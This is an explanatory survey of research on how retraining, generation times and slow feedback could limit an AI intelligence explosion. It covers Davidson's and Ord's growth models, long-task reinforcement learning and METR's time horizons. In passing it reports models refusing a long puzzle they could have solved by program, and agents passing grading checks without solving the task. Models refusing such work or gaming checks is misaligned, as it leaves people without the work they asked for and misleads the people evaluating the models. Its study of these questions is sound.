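In the spreadsheet, research and training happen at the same time but share the chips. Research gets only half the computing power, so the first doubling of cumulative research effort takes about 60 days instead of 30. Some of the threefold delay therefore comes from dividing the chips rather than from waiting.

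An even split of computing power probably gives training too large a share. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that most of the computing power in AI research and development goes into producing data and internal research rather than final training runs. A developer that divided its chips this way would do research faster than in the spreadsheet but retrain more slowly, so it is hard to tell whether the total delay would be longer or shorter.

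### Improvements without retraining

In the version of the spreadsheet with retraining, every improvement helps only after more training, while in the other version every improvement helps immediately. Davidson considers the version without retraining appropriate for better prompting, better use of tools, cheaper ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning (brief further training for a particular purpose). The two versions are extremes, since a real developer would make both kinds of improvement. Davidson thinks the improvements that avoid retraining could possibly be enough for a very fast explosion.

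Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already studied these improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training run and tried to express their value in a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain", by estimating how many times more computing power an ordinary training run would have needed to produce the same improvement in test scores. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that took five times as much computing power to train, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

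Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used more than 20 times as much computing power. Asking a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests with no extra training, though each answer needed about ten times as much computing power to produce.

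The gains were often narrow. Training a model on human examples and preferences, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions but nothing on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers and were not highly confident in any single estimate. They also could not tell how much the techniques would be worth in combination.

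For the question of retraining, whether developers can keep finding new post-training improvements matters more than how large the gains are. Step-by-step reasoning took little compute to add in 2023, but developers have since trained it into their models, so adding it again would not bring the same gain. Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate of the returns to research by nearly half to account for post-training improvements, but warn that the returns might diminish steeply if the base model never changed.

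The best evidence so far is Ivanov's finding that open-weight reasoning models improved about half as fast when the quality of the base model was held fixed. If the same were true in a software explosion, the delay would probably be well below the threefold figure, because much of the progress would not have to wait for a new base model. Some delay would remain, because the post-training behind much of that progress still takes weeks or months at a frontier company.

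### A drag, if runs can keep shrinking

In both of Davidson's calculations, retraining slows AI progress. The slowdown is mild if developers shorten their training runs before automation arrives, and considerable if their runs are still long when it does.

Neither calculation could have produced a limit, because neither includes a minimum time for training. Both also leave out most of the other time a generation takes. More efficient training does not shorten a test that has to run for weeks, and Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe. Collecting data may also take time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems that have surpassed people will need better data than any that exists, and that creating it will slow an explosion but not stop it.

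Davidson's model is therefore a good argument against assuming that training runs will always take three months. It shows that progress can keep accelerating as long as runs keep getting shorter, but it doesn't show how short the whole loop can become.

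## Ord's analysis of the time between generations

In Davidson's model, progress can keep accelerating because training runs keep getting shorter. In an August 2026 paper, Toby Ord works out how quickly the time between generations must fall for capability to reach infinity at a finite date, and what kinds of growth remain possible once it stops falling.

### An equation that reaches infinity

Economists' models of recursive self-improvement often come down to one equation:

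dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into research. If r is 1, twice the capability brings twice the rate of improvement, and A grows exponentially with a constant doubling time. If r is less than 1, the doubling time lengthens. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, so A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

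In Davidson's median case, where the pace of progress doubles with every five doublings of software, r is 1 + 1/5, or 1.2.

Ord explains where r comes from using the economist Charles Jones's theory of growth, in which

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. A λ below 1 represents duplicated work and a β above 0 represents ideas getting harder to find, two effects that Davidson and Houlden also allow for. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The exponents on A then add up to r = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden assume that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.12, which gives an r of 1.18.

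Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The equation could still describe much of the growth before some limit applies. Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that the model leaves something out, and this equation leaves out the time it takes for an improvement to reach a working AI.

### Early models by Solomonoff and Moravec

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) described an early version of such a loop. In Ord's simplified retelling, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the work of improving them. The AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, which adds up to 4 years for the whole infinite series.

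Solomonoff himself projected slower progress, at a pace that depended on spending. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every four years, and that it would double every two once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. If $100 million buys machines equal to all human computer scientists, and someone spends $10 million a year on them, his equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Spending $1 million a year delays this only to about 21 years. Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted only that the artificial community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

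In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce all new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Growth is then exponential if their speed is proportional to existing knowledge, but reaches infinity in a finite time if their speed is proportional to the square of existing knowledge. Moravec was surprised that so small a change in the strength of the feedback was enough.

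Four years later, Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent r above 1 makes capability infinite at a finite date, and that an r closer to 1 only delays that date. With the other constants set to 1, capability becomes infinite at time 10 if r is 1.1 and at time 100 if r is 1.01. But he also found a function, A(1 + log A), that grows slightly faster than A and slower than any higher power of A. If capability A grows at this rate, it outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

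Growth can therefore be super-exponential without being singular, although the equation with A^r never produces this kind of growth. Only a narrow range of continuous equations does. Ord's main contribution is to show that the range is much wider when improvements arrive one generation at a time.

### Growth in generations

Let A_n be the capability of the AI after n generations, and suppose that each generation adds an amount that depends on the one before:

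A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) is A² and capability starts at 1, the next five generations reach 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Capability reaches infinity after one unit of time under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², but it always stays finite in the version with generations, because only finitely many generations come before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

If every generation in this example takes three months, the doubling time falls from three months in the first generation to about eight days in the fifth. But this requires the gain per generation to rise from a factor of 2 to 1,807, which no real developer is likely to achieve.

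Ord then lets the generations differ in length. If T_n is the time that generation n takes, his theorem says that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number.
2. A_n eventually passes every finite level.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

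Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times don't add up to a finite total, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If A_n always stays below some level, so does A, however many generations there are. The two conditions are also sufficient together, because if both hold, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before that date.

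The total time stays finite only if generations shorten quickly enough. If generation n takes 1/n as long as the first, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If it takes 1/n² as long, the total is about 1.64 times the length of the first generation. Moravec had already found the border between these cases in a version of Solomonoff's model, where faster computers shorten each generation. The total is finite if generation n is faster than the first by slightly more than a factor of n.

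If generation times fail the Zeno condition, A cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much it grows per generation. In Ord's first example, A never reaches infinity even though generation n multiplies it by 2^A, because that generation takes time 1/n. In his second example, generation n takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, which is enough for A to reach infinity in finite time.

Whether growth is singular is almost no guide to how fast AI will improve next year, as the two examples show when we put dates on them. Suppose the first generation takes a month and A starts at 1. In the example without a singularity, A has over 600 digits after four generations, which take just over two months. In the example with one, A is only a little above 500 after 100 months, and then reaches infinity within three weeks.

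The theorem avoids one difficulty with measuring capability, which is that the doubling time depends on the scale. If A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. But not all pairs of measures reach infinity together. Ord points out that effective compute could become unlimited while AI stayed weak at tasks with no clean way to grade the answers.

### What happens when generations stop getting shorter

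If there is a minimum generation time, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. Its growth then depends on the gain per generation. If each generation adds the same amount, capability eventually rises in a straight line and the doubling time gets longer. If each generation multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into an exponential. If the factor keeps growing, growth is faster than exponential.

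Ord finds the constant factor quite plausible and describes the explosion that would result in four phases, numbered from zero:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth is super-exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Generation times reach their minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than in phase 0.
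- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

For example, suppose that every generation doubles capability. The first takes six months and each one after that is 10% shorter. With no minimum time per generation, capability reaches infinity after 60 months. With a minimum of one month, the generations stop shortening after about 50 months, when capability is about 130,000 times its starting level. By month 60 it has doubled ten more times, to about 130 million times. If every generation took six months, capability would be about 1,000 times its starting level by month 60.

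The doubling time equals the generation time throughout this example, yet progress accelerates for four years, until the generation time reaches its minimum.

Phase 2 is the limit described at the start, except that the doubling time could level off well below the generation time if each generation brings several doublings. Ord doesn't estimate the minimum and gives no measurements showing that the factor would stay constant, so the phases describe one possible path rather than a forecast. The ceiling in phase 3 could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, and it could take effect soon after phase 2 begins.

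Generation times might also rise again. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that checking improvements may require more resources and that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next. Progress could also slow for reasons unrelated to generation time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams doing the same work produce hardly more than one team. If many more AI researchers can't divide the work well, progress will be slower than the usual equation implies, even if every improvement takes effect immediately.

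### What a fixed delay costs

In a model with separate generations, all of a generation's gains arrive at once. A developer whose projects overlap gets improvements more continuously, each one some time after the research that made it possible. Ord mentions an equation that suits this case, in which the rate of improvement depends on what capability was one generation time earlier. He gives no numbers for it. The simplest version is

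dA/dt = kA(t − T)

where A(t − T) is capability at a time T before the present. The figures below are a new calculation from this equation, not Ord's.

Suppose that capability would double every month if there were no delay. With a delay, growth is still exponential in the long run, but the AI doing the research is always out of date. If the doubling time is D, capability has grown by a factor of 2^(T/D) during the delay, so progress is slower by that factor than it would be with the newest AI. In months, this gives

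D = 2^(T/D)

which has one solution for each delay.

| Delay (T), months | Doubling time (D), months | Speed compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 42% |
| 6 | 3.4 | 29% |

When the doubling time and the delay are both two months, the AI whose research is now taking effect is exactly half as capable as the newest one, so growth runs at half its undelayed rate. The delay already slows growth noticeably when it is shorter than the doubling time, and the slowdown increases smoothly through the point where the two are equal.

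These delays slow progress slightly less than in Davidson's spreadsheet, probably in part because his developer diverts half its computing power from research to retraining, while the equation leaves the computing power for research unchanged.

If the delay stays the same, each halving of the doubling time requires a larger increase in research productivity than the last. With a delay of three months, cutting the doubling time from six months to three requires research to become 2.8 times as productive at any given level of AI capability. Cutting it from three months to one and a half requires a further factor of 4, and the next two halvings require factors of 8 and 32. A fixed delay therefore never completely stops the doubling time from falling, but it may do so in practice.

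This analysis assumes that all progress passes through the loop. If half the improvements took effect immediately and half had to wait three months, the doubling time would be about 1.6 months instead of 2.4. Ivanov's results for open-weight models suggest that a mixture is realistic, although improvements that don't need a better base model may still have to wait for post-training. Human research that doesn't depend on better AI would also avoid the delay.

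The equation also assumes that research speeds up only in proportion to capability. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) covers stronger feedback. In its model, the amount of research labour depends on capability one delay ago, and the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on capability now. Any fixed delay rules out a singularity, but growth still accelerates if the returns to research are above 1. In the long run, the total number of doublings grows over each delay by a factor equal to those returns. With returns of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median, a developer that had achieved 10 doublings would have 12 after one more delay and 14.4 after another. The doubling time would fall from about half the delay in the first of those periods to about 40% of it in the second.

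Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves delay out of his model. He models progress in the share of research tasks that AI can do and in how much research each chip can support. He finds that both must improve fast enough for AI progress to keep accelerating, which happens in 49% of his simulations. In his model, the conditions for lasting acceleration are the same as those for reaching infinity at a finite date. Adding a fixed delay would remove the infinity from all of those simulations but would probably leave growth accelerating in many of them.

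### A second model with a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches delay differently, by asking what happens after one small extra improvement in AI's ability to do research. The improvement makes later research more productive, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one is harder to find. The ratio of these two effects works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The improvement's effects grow from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

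The ratio depends on how much a better AI could help research, how much of that help survives testing and training to reach the next model, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. It doesn't depend on the length of the cycle, so in this model a delay affects how fast improvements build on one another but not whether they do.

As research gets faster, the delay becomes the main constraint. If the delay is T and the reproduction number is R, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least T / log₂(R) to double. This is the usual relation between doubling time and generation time, with R in place of the gain per generation. With a delay of six months, the shortest possible doubling time is six months if R is 2 and three months if R is 4. This limit applies only to the effect of the extra improvement, and overall capability can rise faster for other reasons, such as more chips or researchers.

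Burtsev's simulations use a six-month delay and set one capability threshold for artificial general intelligence, or broad competence across many tasks, and a higher one for superintelligence. Going from general intelligence to superintelligence takes 72 years with no feedback from AI to research. With the strongest feedback simulated, it takes 0.45 years, which is less than the delay. By then, research is moving so fast that it reaches superintelligence using only AI from six months earlier, which had not yet reached general intelligence.

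The specific years in the simulation mean little, because the strength of the feedback is illustrative and the basic pace comes from surveys that put general AI around 2050. But the simulation does show that a long loop doesn't guarantee a long wait between one level of capability and a much higher one.

### What measurements can settle

Nobody can tell from a few years of data whether growth is heading for a singularity, because the conditions in the theorem concern the whole future of the process. Slow growth now could speed up later, and fast growth could slow down. Ord's example is a capability measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. In many economic models, this would count as growth towards a singularity, but if the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date.

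Ord still considers it some evidence for an explosion if, over some period, each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%, and some evidence against one if the rate rises by less. But near the border between these cases, tiny differences can determine whether an explosion happens, and existing measures of capability are too rough to detect them. Burtsev adds that fast progress is weak evidence by itself, because more money and chips can produce it without self-sustaining feedback, and that a feedback loop that has only just become self-sustaining may look like ordinary progress.

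Ord considers a large speed-up dangerous even without a singularity. If AI made progress ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, a decade of progress at the human-only rate would happen every year. A doubling time of six months would become 18 days. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he found such an explosion credible and considered the possible speed-ups among the biggest issues in AI.

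Such a speed-up is much easier to achieve if the loop gets shorter. If the delay in the equation above stayed at three months, cutting the doubling time from six months to 18 days would require research to become over 200 times as productive. If the delay also became ten times shorter, research would need to become only ten times as productive.

There is a good case for Ord's proposal to make the leading AI companies report the time between generations, because so much depends on it. Public capability trends can't replace these reports, because they don't show whether an acceleration comes from shorter generations or from larger gains per generation, which are harder to sustain.

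A useful report would have to include the date each model began to help with research inside the company, as well as its public release date. Burtsev also lists the length of the development cycle and the share of AI's research gains that reaches the next model among the quantities worth measuring. A company with a short cycle could still progress slowly if that share were small.

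## Training on tasks that take longer to finish

Ord's analysis covers delays that shrink and delays that stay the same, but the wait for training feedback could also grow with each generation of models. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a task usually can't be graded until it ends. More capable models need harder tasks to learn from, and harder tasks tend to take longer.

### Why more chips do not shorten the wait

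The training goes in rounds. In each one, the current model makes a batch of attempts, a grader scores them, and the training process updates the weights. The next batch comes from the updated model. If every update waits for its own batch, training takes at least

number of successive updates × length of an attempt

At an hour per attempt, 1,000 updates take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. At a day per attempt, they take 2.7 years.

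More chips let a developer run more attempts at once. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training on very long tasks at the Chinese company Alibaba. One set-up used 512 attempts for each update, 16 at each of 32 problems, so 1,000 updates would require 512,000 attempts. If each attempt lasted an hour, running them one after another would take 58 years, while running each update's attempts in parallel would take 42 days. Adding more chips would not shorten this further, because the updates have to happen in order.

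Extra chips also do little to speed up a single attempt, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the longest 1% of answers were over ten times as long as the median. It argues that developers can't simply drop these answers, because they contain the reasoning that models most need to learn. Waiting for attempts to finish takes up most of the training time even when the system works on an update and the next attempts simultaneously. In one experiment in *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), the attempts took 264 seconds of a 266-second round.

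### The Feedback Information Loop

Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, call this delay the Feedback Information Loop. They define it as the time an AI system takes to receive feedback after making a prediction or a batch of predictions. The loop has three stages: producing an answer, verifying it and using the result. For simplicity, they count only verification time, which depends on the problem rather than the algorithm. They hypothesize that longer loops will fundamentally limit methods that learn purely from data.

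AI's best-known successes had very short feedback loops. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about 4.9 million games, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned from about 5 million problems. In both, verifying a result took less than a second. The paper lists several fields where verification is slower, and the right-hand column below multiplies the paper's times by 1,000.

| Field | Time to verify one result | 1,000 verifications in a row |
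|---|---|---|
| Programs for AI chips | 2 to 30 minutes | 1.4 to 21 days |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 minutes to 1 hour | 1.4 to 42 days |
| Operating-system kernels | About 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Chemical synthesis | 1 hour to several weeks | 42 days to over 50 years |
| Automated research on language models | Under a day to several months | Under 2.7 years to over 200 years |

The paper's most alarming figures, such as 114 years at an hour per verification, assume a million verifications in a row. But its own formula allows for parallel ones. If k verifications run at once, each takes a time τ, and the developer has a total time B, the number completed is

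M = kB/τ

With 1,000 running at once, a million hour-long verifications take 42 days.

The limit depends on how many updates a model needs, and estimates vary widely. Rozanov and colleagues cite a model that learned competition mathematics from 817 examples, which they count as over 12,000 training steps because it was trained on each example 15 times. Wang and colleagues' largest model needed 48 updates to raise its score from 52.5% to 58.5% on a test of building software from a written description. If each update took a day, 48 updates would take about seven weeks and 12,000 would take about 33 years.

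Rozanov and colleagues propose using human expertise to make each attempt more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. If expertise raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to 99%. They tried this on 100 tasks that required writing programs for AI chips. Six models wrote programs, saw the test results and revised their work. They did this with and without expert advice for each stage of getting the program to compile, then run, then give correct answers, then go faster.

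The advice raised the share of correct programs for every model, from 21% to 33% for the best one but only from 22% to 23% for one with extra training on code. It did little for speed. Rozanov and colleagues prompted the models rather than training them, and they didn't vary the delay. The experiment therefore supports their remedy on a task where the feedback loop takes minutes, but it doesn't test whether slow feedback limits training.

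### Why had progress not slowed already?

In *Questions about the Future of AI*, published in 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an AI might need to do two hours of computer work before anyone could see whether the work was right, and asked whether this would slow progress. A year later, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, Patel observed that progress still seemed fast and offered prizes for essays on several questions, including why this was so. The contest drew over 600 entries, but none of the three winners announced in *blog prize winners* chose this question.

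Patel had expected a slowdown because longer tasks require more computation for each graded result, and because AI companies could not soon repeat the huge increase in reinforcement learning that had produced OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a coin toss. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that a task at the edge of a model's ability can take more than a million tokens, so the model learns less than one bit per million tokens. Pretraining offers roughly a million times as much information for the same computation, but a bit about whether a project worked may be worth much more than a bit about the next word on a web page.

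In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke suggests three answers. One is that companies may be wasting much less of their computing power. Goedecke repeats a story that an early GPT-4 run added up many small numbers in too imprecise a format, and argues that fixing such bugs could more than make up for the extra computing power that longer tasks need. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, and a company can fix each bug only once.

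Goedecke also doubts that people can tell how fast AI is improving, because they can easily spot the mistakes of a less intelligent system but struggle to judge one more intelligent than they are. The growth of "raw intelligence" may therefore have slowed without anyone noticing. This is a fair warning about impressions, but it applies less to METR's time horizons, which depend on whether models complete particular tasks.

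The most convincing of the three is that useful ability depends on persistence, familiarity with tools and attention to earlier parts of a task as well as intelligence, and developers may be able to improve these with few resources. Goedecke's example is an Apple study in which models failed a puzzle that needed hundreds of moves. The models could easily have written a program to solve it, but they refused to try because it would take so many moves. Goedecke suspects that training on longer tasks made later models more persistent. If so, longer tasks may have sped up progress, even though each one took more computation.

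All three answers concern computation or ability. They leave out clock time, for which there is a simpler explanation.

### Human hours and model hours

METR's time horizons measure how long a task takes a person, but training only has to wait for the model to finish it. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that a person reads and thinks the equivalent of 100,000 tokens in a working day. A task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days, would then involve about 200,000 tokens. *Replay, Don't Resample* recorded models writing at 36 and 102 tokens per second. At those speeds, a model would write 200,000 tokens in about 33 to 93 minutes.

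A thousand updates would then take between 23 and 64 days. If the model needed the full 16 hours for each attempt, the same number of updates would take almost two years. Real attempts could be slower than the 23-to-64-day estimate assumes, because models often write out far more reasoning than a person would go through, and a test program that takes an hour to run takes an hour whether a model or a person starts it.

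Speed only postpones the problem. Wang and colleagues' 48 updates took 75 hours. Suppose a developer always needs 48 updates, and training time doubles every four months along with METR's time horizons. After about 21 months, this kind of reinforcement learning would take four months, as long as the time horizons take to double. This forecast assumes models do not get faster and nobody improves the training method, both of which are unlikely.

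### Updating before every attempt has finished

The Alibaba system made 48 updates in about 75 hours, or one about every 94 minutes, although on most problems the slowest attempt ran for at least four hours. It could update this often because it trained on finished attempts while others were still running, and moved chips between training and running attempts as needed. A simpler system that also did both at once, but gave each a fixed set of chips, took 135 hours to make 48 updates. In tests by Hu and colleagues, letting training continue without the slowest attempts made it up to 2.12 times as fast overall.

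The drawback is that some of the data is stale. By the time a long attempt ends, the model may have been updated several times and may no longer make the same mistakes. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured the effect on mathematics problems. Allowing more staleness slowed early learning, most of all when attempts could be up to eight updates old. When Li and colleagues discarded the stalest surplus attempts, they used 47% less chip time to match the results of waiting for every attempt to finish.

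If training still works on attempts that began eight updates earlier, the model can be updated about eight times in the time one attempt takes. With attempts that last a day, 1,000 updates would take about 125 days instead of 1,000, but the total time would still grow in proportion to the length of an attempt.

Other training methods may tolerate older data. Evolution strategies test many versions of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and shift the weights towards the versions that did best. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that this method lost only a little accuracy on a simulated shopping task, even when every measurement was stale. Developers can also train on stored attempts. A round of this took 44 seconds in *Replay, Don't Resample*, although a model first had to make the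 attempts.

### Credit for part of a task

If a task has many parts and the grader rewards only complete success, a model may almost never get a reward. A model that gets each part right 90% of the time will complete 8 parts in a row 43% of the time, but 50 parts only about 0.5% of the time. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of attempts needed to learn a task can grow exponentially with the number of parts. Its solution is to reward each intermediate result the model reaches.

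In a test on artificial mathematics problems of different lengths, rewarding progress did slightly worse than rewarding only the final answer on 8-step problems, with 65% correct against 68%. It did far better on 16-step problems, with 42% against 8%, and scored 19% against 9% on 24-step problems. Rewarding progress therefore helps on long tasks, though the model still failed most of the longest ones.

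Training speed and results also depend on which actions get feedback or credit. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave feedback only on the actions that seemed to have caused a failure. Its models scored up to 13.6 percentage points higher than models that got feedback at every turn, and each training step took less than half as long. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps mattered. This improved results in a simulated science environment with 30% fewer interactions.

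Partial credit mostly reduces the number of attempts, but it can also shorten them. Wang and colleagues set a time limit and graded whatever work the model had finished by then. The difficulty is knowing what counts as progress. Fu and colleagues judged it using a worked solution to each problem, but nobody has one for an open research question.

### Learning long tasks from short ones

Developers could avoid much of the waiting if practice on short tasks also made models better at long ones. There is reason to expect some of this, because a model can learn to make fewer errors from tasks of any length, and fewer errors let it finish longer tasks. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of finishing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can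 finish with the same chance of success. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes can finish even longer tasks.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether training on short tasks prepares a model for longer ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model trained on four-step workflows completed only 5 of 20 workflows with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. Models trained on the longer workflows completed at least 17 of 20. Shorter training tasks worked better when Fu and colleagues tested models on very hard mathematics problems. They trained one model on attempts of up to 4,000 tokens and another on attempts of up to 8,000, then gave both 16,000 tokens to work with. The model trained on shorter attempts did better, perhaps because the other had learned to guess an answer before it ran out of tokens.

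A model may also learn more from a long example than from a short one. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained on records of long stretches of work at a computer's command line. It scored 3 percentage points higher than another model built on the same base model, with less than a tenth as many training examples. A developer might therefore wait longer for each example and still finish sooner.

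These experiments used small or medium-sized models and tasks that a computer could check. They make it unlikely that training time must grow in proportion to task length, but they don't show that it can stay constant.

### Results that take months

Some results take a long time because they depend on slow processes in the world. According to Epoch AI, researchers may spend months forming hypotheses, designing experiments and running them before they can tell whether they chose a good research direction. A faster model would shorten the thinking, but the experiments would take just as long. Slow results also make work harder for human researchers. Epoch AI quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that experiments become much harder to iterate on when models take three hours to respond. Researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but they often need one result before they can choose the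 next experiment. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines".

Long tasks are also harder to grade. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that simple checks, such as whether an agent reached the right screen, become less informative as tasks get longer, because agents have more ways to pass them without solving the problem.

A comparison in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, suggests that how easily a task can be checked matters more than how long it takes. On large software projects where tests could quickly show what was wrong, AI did as much useful work as a person would in 3 to 12 months, because it could keep testing and fixing its own code. On an AI research task that needed good ideas, it made as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. Redwood reports that AI's judgment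 was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

Redwood also thinks that skills learned on shorter tasks might transfer to longer ones without much difficulty. This is a guess, but it matters a lot because no developer can run thousands of successive updates on research projects that each take months.

### Whether automated research improves only what it can measure

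Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this difficulty will confine automated research to a narrow kind of progress. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Reed argues that an isolated data centre full of AI researchers would improve whatever its tests measured and would only appear to be approaching superintelligence.

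The argument starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. For most work, the internet holds descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. Software is the main exception, because the code is the work. Learning more efficiently from data won't help where there is no data. Reed says simulation won't help either, because AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and because some facts, such as what customers will want, don't exist until customers have a real product to choose. Models would therefore have to learn by doing real work in the economy, which is slow. Reed also warns about tests, noting that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark.

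If Reed is right, the generation time for most abilities includes months or years of use by real customers, and faster training would barely shorten it. The weakest part of the argument is Reed's doubt that reinforcement learning generalises. Reed had seen no compelling evidence that it does, but three months later *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reported that training on 363 long tasks involving various software tools had improved a model's scores on two software-engineering benchmarks, although none of the tasks involved software engineering. This is only modest evidence against Reed, because using software tools is very different from running a company.

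Forethought answers a similar objection by distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method can train a network to master either game. Automated researchers could therefore develop a better learning method inside a data centre and apply it to other work later. If the method needed no more examples than a person does, Forethought thinks companies could gather enough data on most jobs in a few months. AI companies can also observe AI research directly, so their systems can practise it without waiting for customers.

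Forethought partly agrees with Reed, accepting that abilities far from AI research may improve much more slowly at first. Reed's argument is strong for those abilities but weaker as a reason to expect the research loop itself to stall.

Forethought expects data problems to slow an explosion without stopping it, because they would lengthen each step by about the same proportion. If steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and poor data made each 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. This reasoning applies to data that is harder to produce, but not to results that take a fixed time to arrive. If each original step instead required an extra three-month wait for an experiment's outcome, the steps would take 15, 9 and 6 months, and no later step could take less than three months.

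A developer could avoid that floor if small, quick experiments were enough to guide the research. Redwood thinks that AI that is extremely good at easily checked tasks might make very large gains this way. But it says that most machine-learning research at AI companies needs either expensive tests or good judgment.

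## METR's tests and the time it takes to assess a model

METR's time horizons mostly cover software tasks that a computer can grade, which is the kind of work AI does best. They are also the usual evidence for how fast capabilities double, so any claim that the doubling time now equals the time it takes to train and assess a model depends on how METR tests models and how precise the results are. The tests also take time, which could lengthen the process of training and assessing a model.

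### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast, takes eight hours.

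Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while being timed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

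p = σ(β(log h − log t))

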